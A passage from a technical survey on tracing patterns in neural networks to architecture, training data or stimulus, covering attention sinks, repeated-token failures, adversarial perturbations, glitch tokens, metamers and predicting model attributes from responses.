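The repeated-token argument has a practical consequence because many attention heads in trained language models put most of their weight on the first token, even when it is irrelevant to the text. Attention heads are the units that compute separate sets of attention weights, and this pattern is called an attention sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token receives the most attention in 98 per cent of heads in LLaMA, Meta's family of models, and other widely used models.

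*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how Xiao and colleagues came across the effect while trying to save memory by discarding old tokens from long texts. The models became drastically worse at predicting text once the first few tokens were gone, and keeping the first four fixed this.

One explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is useful, so the excess goes to a token where it has little effect. Gu and colleagues found that the first token typically has an unusually small value vector, so attending to it adds little to the output. Sinks did not appear when they trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not sum to one. In their standard training runs, sinks emerged only after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, so the architecture alone doesn't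 produce them.

Gu and colleagues also measured sinks on sequences of 64 tokens. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token's average weight exceeded 0.3. The table gives the percentage of such heads:

| Model | Position information | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Learned vectors added to tokens | 77 | 70 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | Rotary | 97 | 75 | 0 |
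| LLaMA2-7B | Rotary | 92 | 90 | 0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Rotary | 99 | 91 | 0 |

In the three rotary models, every copy of a repeated token has the same state as the first, so none stands out and attention spreads across them. In GPT2-XL, the first position vector still marks the first token. When Gu and colleagues swapped that vector with the fifth, the share of heads with a sink at the first position fell from 62 to 1 per cent, and 58 per cent of heads had a sink at the fifth. Repeated tokens therefore reveal a difference between two ways of encoding position that ordinary text does not, but seeing it requires access to the attention weights.

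### Tracing a failure to the sink circuit

People first noticed a problem with repetition when they asked models to repeat one word indefinitely. Some models continue for a while and then switch to unrelated text. After many repetitions of "poem", LLaMA-1 wrote about the United States in the nineteenth century. Such long runs are rare in training text, so unfamiliarity could have been enough to explain the switch. Yona and colleagues looked for a more specific explanation, mainly in LLaMA-2.

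They first examined the attention weights and found that, in the middle layers, repeated copies of "the" received about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence. An early layer also gives the first token an extremely large state, and as the number of repetitions grew, the states of the copies approached that size.

To find the source of these large states, Yona and colleagues ranked the neurons of that layer by their contribution to the start token's state, then set the outputs of the top-ranked ones to zero. In LLaMA-2, silencing two neurons greatly reduced the states of both the start token and the repeated tokens. This is stronger evidence than the similarity between those states, because it shows that the same neurons produce both.

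The neurons depend on a signal from the first attention layer. In LLaMA-2, heads in this layer tend to attend to tokens different from the current one. The first token has no others to attend to, so its output contains only its own value, which marks it as first. The layer therefore detects only that a token's output contains no other tokens' values, and a long run of identical tokens produces nearly the same result. When Yona and colleagues placed 500 copies of a word after a start token and a short prefix, the first attention layer's output approached its output for the word alone.

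This account also explains an apparent conflict with Gu and colleagues, who report that repetition makes the sink disappear, while Yona and colleagues report that it creates new ones. Both found that the copies come to resemble the first token. Without a start token, the match is exact from the second copy onwards, and no position stands out. With a start token and a prefix, the copies become sinks only after many repetitions:

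| Model | Repetitions needed |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,200 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 4,000 |

The number of repetitions alone doesn't determine any particular weight, because a higher number could mean that the model attends more strongly to the start token or that its sink neurons respond only to a closer match.

Yona and colleagues also designed a patch. In ordinary text the second token is not a sink, so the patch copies the sink neuron's value at that token to all later positions. On five standard benchmarks, the patch changed the scores of three models by less than two percentage points. They report that the patch prevents the divergence, but they give examples rather than a success rate.

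It is unclear why repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not create sinks in LLaMA-2. These words may need more repetitions, or they may not activate the sink neurons even when they come first. Testing each word alone at the start of a text would distinguish these explanations. It is also unclear why Yona and colleagues found the behaviour of the first attention layer only in LLaMA-2, since the other models have similar sink neurons.

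### Later tests of the mechanism

*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) tested which property of the first position matters for the sink in five models, all with rotary encoding. Changing the position code in the first token's key had little effect on the sink in four models and strengthened it in Mistral, whose sink was weak without a start token. The researchers then forced the sixteenth token of ordinary text to attend only to itself. The share of heads with a sink at that token rose from 1 to 84 per cent in LLaMA-2. It also rose in the other four models, though only from 4 to 15 per cent in Mistral.

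Kiya and colleagues used repeated tokens to separate the effect of a position attending only to itself from the effect of it receiving only one value. In a sequence of identical tokens, attention spreads over many positions, but the values are all the same. In LLaMA-3.2, every position in such a sequence developed the extremely large state typical of a sink. When the researchers inserted a different token in second or third place, only the positions before it kept these large states. Receiving an unmixed value is therefore enough to trigger the effect, even when a position also attends to others. The pattern was consistent in three of the five models but weaker and more dependent on the chosen tokens in Mistral and Pythia.

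*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) gives a similar explanation. The first token attends only to itself, so the attention layer applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. This transformation moves the token's state in the direction that triggers the large values. Full stops and line breaks can also become sinks by attending mostly to themselves. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces sinks to one early layer that amplifies the first token's state.

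An attention sink doesn't reveal which circuit produces it. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that GPT-2's sinks come from a circuit that includes learned position vectors and constants added to the queries. Each component of this circuit is unnecessary in some other model that still has sinks, so different architectures must produce them in different ways.

### What a model's output reveals about the cause

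Yona and colleagues' theorem relies on the general design of transformers, not on any model's weights. It explains why a long run of one token should resemble a single token. It doesn't predict that a single token will activate a particular neuron, or that this neuron will attract attention and disrupt the output. Training created those connections, and Yona and colleagues had to examine and alter the network to find them.

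Failures on repeated words can also have a different cause. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten. Two answered correctly, but LLaMA-3.2-1B answered 8 and LLaMA-3.2-3B answered 14. LLaMA-3.2-1B had not lost count in the way the repeated-token argument predicts, because a linear formula could recover the correct count from its internal state in every layer after the input, and attention had not collapsed onto a few copies. The wrong answer appeared in a late layer, in the step that processes each position separately. Zeroing the output of that step changed the answer.

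The formula may have measured the length of the prompt instead of counting apples, since the rest of the prompt was always the same. Even so, the information needed for a correct answer was present. The result is compatible with that of Yona and colleagues, because after only ten copies the start token can still receive a large share of the attention. *When More Becomes Less* (2026), which studies how repetition in a prompt affects a model's predictions, notes a similarity to attention sinks but doesn't claim that the mechanism is the same.

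Recent large models still have trouble with repetition. Guo and colleagues asked versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of up to 3,000 letters. The models copied random strings almost perfectly but often failed on long runs of one letter. Given 300 identical letters, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, sometimes too few and sometimes nothing. Guo and colleagues also trained small models with five standard methods of encoding position, including one that adds position codes directly to the tokens. All five did badly on runs of identical letters near the longest training length, so these errors don't reveal how a model encodes position.

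The output can sometimes reveal a specific feature of the architecture, as it does in another of their models. Four attention heads in the model's first layer rotate the values by an amount that depends on position, with periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13 tokens. Together they record a token's distance from a marker as four remainders, and this set of remainders repeats only after 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 tokens. The model copied random strings of 2,008 to 5,000 letters with an average accuracy of 98 per cent. At 5,008 letters, accuracy fell to 0.35 per cent.

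An observer could infer from this collapse that the position code repeats after about 5,005 tokens, but not that it has four periods, because two heads with periods of 55 and 91 would repeat after the same distance. Identical letters gave a much less consistent signal, because confusing two positions does no harm when both contain the same letter. At 5,008 letters, three training runs of the same model scored 73, 91 and 3 per cent.

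## Does a pattern come from the architecture, the training data or the stimulus?

Separate training runs of the same architecture can give very different results, as they did when a model had to copy identical letters. To find out where a pattern comes from, an experimenter has to change one factor at a time.

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, write a perturbation δ as

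δ = A(x, f, ε),

where A is the algorithm that searches for the perturbation, x the image, f the attacked network and ε the largest change allowed. The network has ingredients of its own:

f = train(architecture, data, seed).

The seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, and it determines the network's initial weights. Each ingredient suggests a control:

| What the experimenter changes | If the pattern changes | If the pattern stays the same |
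|---|---|---|
| Training data | It depends on the data | Architecture or stimulus may be enough to explain it |
| Architecture | It depends on the architecture | Data or stimulus may be enough |
| Trained weights, replaced with random ones | It depends on training | Architecture and stimulus are enough |
| Seed | It depends on the particular weights | Networks with this architecture and data share it |
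| Method or strength of stimulation | It depends on the stimulus | It is more likely to reflect the network |

If changing one factor, such as the architecture or the training data, changes the pattern, that factor matters, but its effect may depend on the others. In Caro and colleagues' experiment with hidden signals, for example, what a network learned from the same data depended on its architecture. Changing the random seed provides a baseline for the other comparisons. If patterns from two seeds differ as much as patterns from two architectures, the experiment hasn't shown an effect of architecture.

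Different features of one pattern can also have different sources. In a perturbation computed for a vision transformer, the grid spacing can come from the patch size, the pattern inside each cell from training, and the hard edges from an algorithm that pushes every pixel to its limit.

### Stripes from random filters

In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) studied an untrained unit that applies one filter at every position in a patch of the image, squares the responses and adds them up. In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues had used gradient steps to find the inputs that make such units respond most strongly. These inputs were often waves, even when the filters were random.

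Saxe and colleagues proved why for a patch that wraps around at its edges, with the same reasoning that Tsuzuku and Sato later used to find a layer's most sensitive direction. With a limit on the image's total squared size, the best image puts everything into the wave with the largest gain. The proof assumes nothing about where the filter came from, so it covers random and trained filters alike. (If the filter responds most strongly to uniform brightness, the best image is uniform.)

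For a wave that advances by an angle t from one pixel to the next, the filters 1, −1 and 1, 0, −1 have squared gains of 2 − 2 cos t and 2 − 2 cos 2t. They therefore respond most strongly to stripes that repeat every two and every four pixels respectively. The architecture guarantees that the image with the strongest response is a wave whose wavelength depends on the weights. The network doesn't fix the position of the stripes, so in an optimization their position depends on the starting image.

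In most real networks the patch doesn't wrap around. For these networks, Saxe and colleagues proved that some wave produces an activation within 4k³‖f‖²/n of the maximum, where k is the width of the filter, n the width of the patch and ‖f‖² the sum of the squared weights. The activation can't exceed k²‖f‖², so this guarantee is useful only when the patch is more than four times as wide as the filter.

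A striped optimal input is therefore not evidence that training taught a unit to detect stripes. It is better evidence that the network shares filters across positions, although sharing may matter less in practice than the mathematics suggests. When Saxe and colleagues gave untrained networks a different random filter at each position, classification accuracy fell by an average of only 3.8 percentage points on photographs of toys and 1.5 points on CIFAR-10. Training improved every architecture they tried, but some untrained networks still did better than trained networks with different filter and pooling sizes.

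### What an untrained generator fits first

The deep image prior is a similar control for networks that produce images. In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) gave a convolutional generator random initial weights and a fixed array of random numbers as input, then adjusted the weights until the output matched a single target image. This reverses feature visualization, where the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

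"Deep Image Prior" compared how quickly a network fitted four targets: a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The network fitted the first two much faster. Shuffling leaves the pixel values unchanged, so the difference must come from how they are arranged. Given enough steps, the network could reproduce almost any image, including noise, so its architecture favours natural-looking images only by making them quicker to reach.

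Researchers can use this preference to restore a damaged image by stopping early. Ulyanov and colleagues enlarged small images fourfold and measured accuracy in decibels, where higher is better. On one standard set of images, ordinary interpolation scored 28.43, the untrained network 29.90 and a network trained on many images 32.10. The untrained network achieved about 40 per cent of the trained network's improvement over interpolation. This is only a rough estimate of the architecture's contribution, because the two networks had different designs.

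*A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* (Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues, 2019) connects the effect to shift symmetry. As the number of channels grows without limit, the distribution of images from an untrained generator approaches a stationary Gaussian process, in which the correlation between two pixels depends only on their relative position. If the image wraps around, the modes of the correlation matrix are waves, like those of the ring's weights.

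Chakrabarty and Maji (2019) report in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* that the generator learns low frequencies faster than high ones. If each step removes 10 per cent of the remaining error in a coarse wave and 0.1 per cent in a fine one, then after 50 steps about 0.5 per cent of the coarse error and 95 per cent of the fine error remain. Stopping at that point gives a smooth image.

This smoothness reveals little about the generator's detailed layout. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) describes a much simpler generator that has a similar effect without an encoder, skip connections or trainable filters wider than one pixel. Some details of the layout do affect quality. When Ulyanov and colleagues filled in missing parts of an image, deeper networks did better and networks with skip connections did much worse.

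An untrained generator can also influence visualizations of other networks. Ulyanov and colleagues used one to reconstruct photographs from the activity those photographs produced in AlexNet, an image classifier. An untrained generator avoids the bias that comes from training on photographs, but its architecture still favours some images over others, so smoothness in the reconstruction may come from the generator rather than AlexNet.

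### Perturbations that carry information about the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial perturbations come from the training data. In their account, photographs contain patterns that predict the correct class but are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them. Training a classifier only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using these patterns.

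To test this, they perturbed each training image until a network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. A slightly altered photograph of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on the relabelled images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful.

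In one version, the wrong label was random. In a harder version, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would give the wrong answer. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both tests and added perturbations designed to fool one network but not others with the same architecture and training data. The table gives accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing gives 10 per cent.

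| Training images | Ilyas and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Perturbed, consistent wrong labels | 43.7% | 33.4% |
| Perturbed to fool one network only, random wrong labels | – | 11.3% |
| Perturbed to fool one network only, consistent wrong labels | – | 7.8% |

The results support the view that ordinary perturbations originate in the training data. They also show that some perturbations have a different origin, since the new network learned almost nothing about real photographs from those that fooled only one network. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases.

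Ilyas and colleagues also varied the architecture, training five designs on images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50. The designs that then classified ordinary photographs more accurately were also more easily fooled by the ResNet-50's perturbations when trained normally. A perturbation that works on several networks may therefore reveal what they have all learned from similar data, and some architectures may learn it more readily than others. The data don't explain everything, because Tsuzuku and Sato's fully connected networks mostly lacked the sensitive frequencies of convolutional networks trained on the same images.

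Researchers disagree about what these faint features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many belong to patterns that people also use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to accidents of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as ordinary image features. It argues that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

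### Changing only the seed

Crawford and colleagues measured how often perturbations depend on one network's particular weights. They attacked a ResNet-50, then showed the original and perturbed images to four others that differed only in their seeds. They scored the change in the four networks' average output on a scale where a value near 0 means hardly any change and 1 means as much change as there typically is between ordinary photographs of the two classes.

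The table gives the percentage of successful perturbations that scored below 0.1 and so were largely specific to the attacked network. It compares ordinary training with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights that still work well after small changes, and adversarial training, which uses perturbed images with their correct labels.

| Largest pixel change | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
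|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | 27.8 | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | 16.2 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5 |

The strength of the stimulus affects what a perturbation can reveal. With ordinary training, most perturbations that succeeded at the lowest strength depended on the weights of one network, while nearly all that succeeded at 8/255 exploited something the five networks had in common.

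Crawford and colleagues call these shared weaknesses "data features". The seed control alone doesn't justify the name, because its five networks had the same architecture as well as the same training data. The relabelling experiments provide the evidence that the weaknesses come from the data, and the experiment with five architectures shows that the effect isn't confined to one design.

Perturbations that fool only one network are also fragile. After the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training, 86 per cent of images with these perturbations returned to their correct class. Images with ordinary perturbations stayed in the wrong class about 95 per cent of the time. The random shifts and rotations used to clean up feature visualizations may therefore also remove patterns specific to one set of weights.

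### Training that changes the sensitive frequencies

Networks with the same architecture can be sensitive to very different frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* compared three versions of one convolutional network on CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, waves of all but the lowest frequencies caused many errors. Adversarial training and training on noisy images both made the network much more resistant to high frequencies, but slightly less resistant to the very lowest.

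Adversarial training also changed the perturbations. Those computed for the ordinary network contained more high frequencies than photographs do, while those for the adversarially trained network had a spectrum like that of photographs. *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks* (2022) found that milder changes to training also matter. Training on rescaled images biased a network toward low frequencies, and training on rotated images biased it toward high ones.

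These differences are possible because photographs contain useful information across the spectrum of spatial frequencies. In *A Fourier Perspective*, networks correctly classified more than 30 per cent of ImageNet photographs when the images were blurred into what looked like blobs of colour. They classified 50 per cent correctly using only fine detail that was almost invisible to people.

A low-frequency perturbation may therefore come from a convolutional network with large filters, a vision transformer or an adversarially trained ResNet. The attack method may also be responsible, since *A Fourier Perspective* warns that the statistics of perturbations depend on how the attacker constructs them. Frequency is good evidence about architecture only when all the networks compared were trained and attacked in the same way.

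### Tokens that a language model never learned

Some strings make language models produce garbled or unrelated text. A well-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, trace such failures to a mismatch between the text used to build a model's tokenizer and the text used to train the model. Developers first build the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, by repeatedly merging neighbouring fragments in a sample of text. They then train the model, often on different text, in which some of the tokens may hardly ever appear.

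Some effects of the training data are visible directly in the weights. In many models, each token has its own input vector, which the model learns only from that token's occurrences in the training text. If there are none, the vector keeps its small initial value or shrinks towards zero. Land and Bartolo could count the tokens in the training text of OLMo, an open model, and found that these vectors and similar measures closely tracked how often each token had appeared.

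For each model, Land and Bartolo took the 2 per cent of tokens that looked least trained and gave the model repetitive prompts that make it very likely to output a normal token. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1 per cent. Several models share a tokenizer but not their training text, which provides a natural control:

| Tokenizer | Model | Under-trained tokens | Tokens tested |
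|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo 7B | 178 | 993 |
| Gemma | Gemma 2B | 3,161 | 5,117 |
| Gemma | Gemma 7B | 800 | 5,117 |

The GPT-NeoX tokenizer and the GPT-NeoX 20B model were trained on the same collection of text, and the model has very few under-trained tokens. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has many more. "SolidGoldMagikarp" fails the test in GPT-J and Phi-2, but not in GPT-2.

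The number of such tokens depends on more than the mismatch. The two Gemma models share a tokenizer, but one has four times as many of these tokens as the other, so size or some other aspect of training must matter too. The tokens themselves are more informative than their number. The GPT-2 tokenizer contains fragments of online usernames, which suggests that the text used to build it included the sites where those users posted.

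Under-trained tokens therefore reveal something about a model's tokenizer and training text, but very little about its architecture. The only architectural feature they require is a separate set of weights for each token. A model that read raw bytes would have no token for "SolidGoldMagikarp", so it could not fail on that string because of an under-trained token.

### Reading the attack from the perturbation

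The method of stimulation can produce a clearly identifiable pattern. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, attacked one ResNet-50 with five methods. They used four of the methods at four strengths each, which gave 16 classes. The fifth method, which places a conspicuous patch on the image, gave the seventeenth. A second ResNet-50, trained to identify the class from the perturbation alone, did so with 99.4 per cent accuracy.

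For one of the methods, the strength was easy to determine from the size of the change, because the method takes a single step that changes nearly every pixel by exactly the permitted amount. But the classifier also had to distinguish this method from others with the same limits, including one that takes 250 small steps and one that uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

Accuracy was much lower, at 55 per cent, when the classifier saw the complete attacked image. Nicholson and Emanuele then estimated each perturbation by compressing the attacked image as a JPEG and subtracting the compressed copy from the attacked image. Accuracy rose to 85 per cent, but fell to 72 per cent when they added four weaker versions of one attack.

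They also checked whether the classifier might be using a shortcut. Image quality did not obviously distinguish the attacks, and neither did the wrong answers they produced, because different methods tended to push photographs of a given class towards the same wrong classes. Those wrong answers seem to depend mainly on the attacked network, whereas the perturbation's form also depends strongly on the method.

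Since every attack targeted the same network, the experiment can't show how much information a perturbation contains about architecture. Measuring this would require attacking several architectures with several methods, using several seeds for each. A classifier trained to recognize architectures should then be tested on methods and seeds it wasn't trained on. Otherwise, it might succeed by recognizing individual networks or attack methods.

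### Metamers and discarded information

Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but produce the same response. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created metamers for artificial networks. They started with an image of white noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity as a photograph at a chosen stage of the network. In a network without feedback, all later stages then match as well, including the final classification.

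One study tested people on metamers from ten vision networks, using 16 categories of object. Metamers from early stages often resembled the original photographs, but those from the latest stages were close to unrecognizable, and many looked like noise. The same happened with spoken words in two auditory networks. Networks trained without labels also produced unrecognizable metamers, so labelled training can't be the only cause.

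A stage that averages pixels in pairs shows where the noise comes from. Suppose a photograph contains the values 3 and 1, which average 2, and the optimization starts from the noise values 0 and 2, which average 1. The gradient raises both pixels equally, giving 1 and 3. Their average now matches the photograph's, but their difference is still that of the noise. In general, gradient descent on a linear stage never changes the part of the starting image that the stage discards.

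Many metamers of this stage would show that only the sum of each pair matters, and so reveal the size and position of the pairs. But a learned filter with two equal weights and a stride of 2 would produce exactly the same metamers, so they don't show whether the architecture fixed this computation or training produced it.

Patterns from deeper stages are harder to attribute. People were more likely to recognize a network's metamers if other networks recognized them too. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has some insensitivities of its own that the task does not require. Changing the training or the architecture made the metamers more recognizable, so both matter. But a difference between two networks' metamers is evidence about architecture only if it is larger than the difference between metamers from the same network trained with two different seeds.

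### Feeding a language model its own output

Feeding a model's output back into it resembles the repeated steps in the eight-unit ring, so one might expect the network's preferred patterns to emerge. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked several models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The texts tended to alternate between two similar groups of wordings, with each paraphrase resembling the one two steps earlier.

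Such a loop must eventually repeat itself if the program always gives the same output for the same text and the texts can't grow beyond some length. The models had some randomness, but at each step Wang and colleagues kept the most probable of ten candidates, which made the process more predictable. The quick settling and the period of two still need to be explained.

They point out that paraphrasing is reversible, because a sentence is a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase. The instruction also discourages the model from returning the text unchanged. If two wordings are each other's most likely paraphrase, the loop alternates between them.

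To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues calculated

τ = 1 − average difference between each text and the one two steps earlier.

On English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. Other reversible tasks, such as polishing a text or translating it back and forth, gave similar scores. But a text that stopped changing would also score a perfect 1, so you can't tell a cycle from a fixed point by τ alone. In translation, alternating between two languages is part of the task, but for paraphrasing, comparing all the rounds directly does show the alternation.

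The cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues switched randomly between four prompts. It also persisted when they alternated between GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so it can't depend on the weights of one model. It more likely comes from the task combined with preferences that the models share.

Those shared preferences could come from similar training text or from the transformer architecture, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Testing untrained language models would not help, because they can't paraphrase. The period of two isn't distinctive either, since fast flicker in Rule and colleagues' model of the cortex also produces a pattern that repeats every second flash. The cycle would be evidence about architecture if language models of a different design, trained on the same text and given the same instructions, did not settle into it.

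## How much of a network can be recovered from its responses?

The controls in the previous section change one ingredient of a network at a time to find the source of a pattern. An experimenter with thousands of networks of known design can also train another model to infer a network's ingredients from its responses. This gives a probable answer for networks like those used in the training. Mathematicians have asked the stricter question of when only one set of weights could produce a network's responses.

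### Predicting attributes from answers

In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), Oh, Augustin and colleagues trained 10,000 convolutional networks to recognize the handwritten digits of MNIST. The networks differed in twelve attributes, including filter size, activation function (the non-linear step in each unit) and the part of the dataset they learned from. After discarding the less accurate networks and adding ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks, the researchers had 11,282 classifiers. They used 5,000 to train a metamodel to predict a classifier's attributes from its outputs, and tested it on 1,000 others.

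In the basic version, every classifier received the same 100 ordinary images. For each image it output ten probabilities, one for each digit, so the metamodel received 1,000 numbers per classifier. In another version, Oh and colleagues optimized the 100 images together with the metamodel, producing unnatural inputs that expose differences between classifiers. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for some attributes.

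| Attribute | Chance | Ordinary images | Optimized images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling or none | 50.0 | 94.9 | 99.5 |
| Filter size | 50.0 | 84.6 | 97.7 |
| Activation function | 25.0 | 80.6 | 88.4 |
| Number of convolutional layers | 33.3 | 67.1 | 80.3 |
| Number of parameters | 12.5 | 41.7 | 45.2 |
| Training algorithm | 33.3 | 71.8 | 79.3 |
| Part of the dataset | 14.3 | 90.0 | 95.6 |
| Single network or ensemble | 50.0 | 54.0 | 60.2 |
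| Average of all twelve attributes | 34.9 | 73.4 | 80.1 |

The optimized images helped most with predicting the filter size and the number of convolutional layers, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points for each. Oh and colleagues also designed images that each test for a single attribute. One of them makes classifiers with max-pooling tend to answer "1" and those without it "0", and that one answer correctly showed whether a classifier had max-pooling 94.8 per cent of the time. Designing the image required thousands of networks whose architecture was already known.

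Most of the information lies in the digits that a classifier ranks as unlikely. When the metamodel received only the most likely digit for each of the 100 ordinary images, its average accuracy fell to 39.5 per cent, barely above chance, because good classifiers nearly always give the same one. With only the least likely digit, it reached 54.4 per cent.

Accuracy also fell on unfamiliar networks. Oh and colleagues trained a metamodel on classifiers with two or three layers of each main type, then tested it on classifiers with four of each. Using optimized images, the metamodel kept 81 per cent of its advantage over chance on the remaining attributes. When the test classifiers instead differed in training algorithm and batch size (the number of examples per training step), it kept 70 per cent. These are mild tests, since all the classifiers shared one basic template and one task.

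For ImageNet, Oh and colleagues had only 19 ready-made networks from five families, such as ResNet and VGG. A metamodel correctly identified an unseen network's family 90.4 per cent of the time from its responses to 100 photographs, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Its training set included other networks from every family, so this result doesn't show how it would perform on a network from a new family.

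### Predicting attributes from perturbations

A perturbation that fools a network also contains information about that network. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) attacked 135 image classifiers, one for each combination of five architectures, three filter sizes, three activation functions and three levels of sparsity (the share of weights set to zero after training). They then trained a small convolutional network to predict these attributes from the perturbations alone. The table shows its accuracy for a standard gradient-based attack on CIFAR-10 images, with pixel changes of at most 8/255. In the last column, the predicting network had only the attacked image and had to estimate the perturbation first.

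| Attribute | Chance | Exact perturbation | Estimated perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 20.0 | 96.1 | 84.6 |
| Filter size | 33.3 | 97.6 | 88.2 |
| Activation function | 33.3 | 95.3 | 85.0 |
| Sparsity | 33.3 | 80.0 | 63.9 |
| All four correct | 0.7 | 73.1 | 46.1 |

Most of this information seems to reach the perturbation through the attacked network's gradient. For ResNet9 classifiers, the predictor's average accuracy was 95 per cent with the gradient-based attack and 44 per cent with a random-search attack that uses no gradients, where chance was 33 per cent. Sparsity is harder to predict because removing weights changes the gradient relatively little. Perturbations made for a network often fool sparser versions of it too, and Yao and colleagues found that the predictor tends to confuse networks when perturbations transfer easily between them.

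The predictor may have achieved its high accuracies by learning to identify each classifier and memorizing its attributes, rather than by recognizing filter sizes or activation functions in general. Its main tests used new photographs but the same 135 trained classifiers. When Yao and colleagues trained it on attacks against one architecture and tested it on another with the same range of filter sizes, activation functions and sparsities, accuracy fell sharply. It also fell on unfamiliar types of attack. Training on several architectures and attacks restored much of the accuracy, but the training data then included the kinds of cases used in the tests.

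### Predicting attributes from generated images

Asnani, Yin and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test in *Reverse Engineering of Generative Models*. They collected 1,000 images from each of 116 image generators, trained a predictor on 104 of the generators and tested it on the other 12, then repeated this with three other test sets. The predictor estimates a faint "fingerprint" in an image, then uses it to predict the loss functions used to train the generator and 15 features of its architecture.

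Some designs are much more common than others, so random guessing would be too easy to beat. Asnani and colleagues instead compared their predictor with one that always gives the average or most common value, and with a copy of their method trained on attributes shuffled between generators.

| | Shuffled attributes | Typical value | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error for numerical features, each scaled from 0 to 1 | 0.184 | 0.164 | 0.149 |
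| Accuracy for other architectural features | 57.5% | 60.4% | 70.6% |
| Accuracy for loss functions | 71.6% | 73.6% | 79.2% |

The images contain a little information about unfamiliar generators. The number of layers ranged from 5 to 95, so an error of 0.149 in that feature would be about 13 layers. Asnani and colleagues suggest that practical use would require an error below 0.1. For generators of faces, the error rose from 0.139 after training on other face generators to 0.213 after training on generators of other things.

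More images from the same generator helped only up to a point. In one test, the error fell from 0.215 with one image to 0.151 with ten, but only to about 0.146 with 500. The remaining error must come from something that more such images can't correct, such as the limited range of generators in the training set.

Guo, Asnani and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing Hyperparameter Dependencies for Model Parsing via Learnable Graph Pooling Network*, improved the predictions by using correlations between design choices. For example, generators with more layers usually have more parameters. Adding these relationships, with the image analysis unchanged, raised accuracy for the non-numerical architectural features from 70.9 to 77.5 per cent. Part of this gain probably comes from knowledge of how people build generators rather than from additional evidence in the image.

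All these predictors choose from options their designers listed. The one by Guo, Asnani and colleagues can't identify a leaky ReLU, a common activation function, because it isn't on the list. High accuracy doesn't explain how an attribute produces its traces. Small filters may produce them by favouring high frequencies, as Caro and colleagues found, but Oh and colleagues don't explain why most of their predictions succeed. A predictor also can't show that no other network would have given the same responses.

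### When the whole function determines the weights

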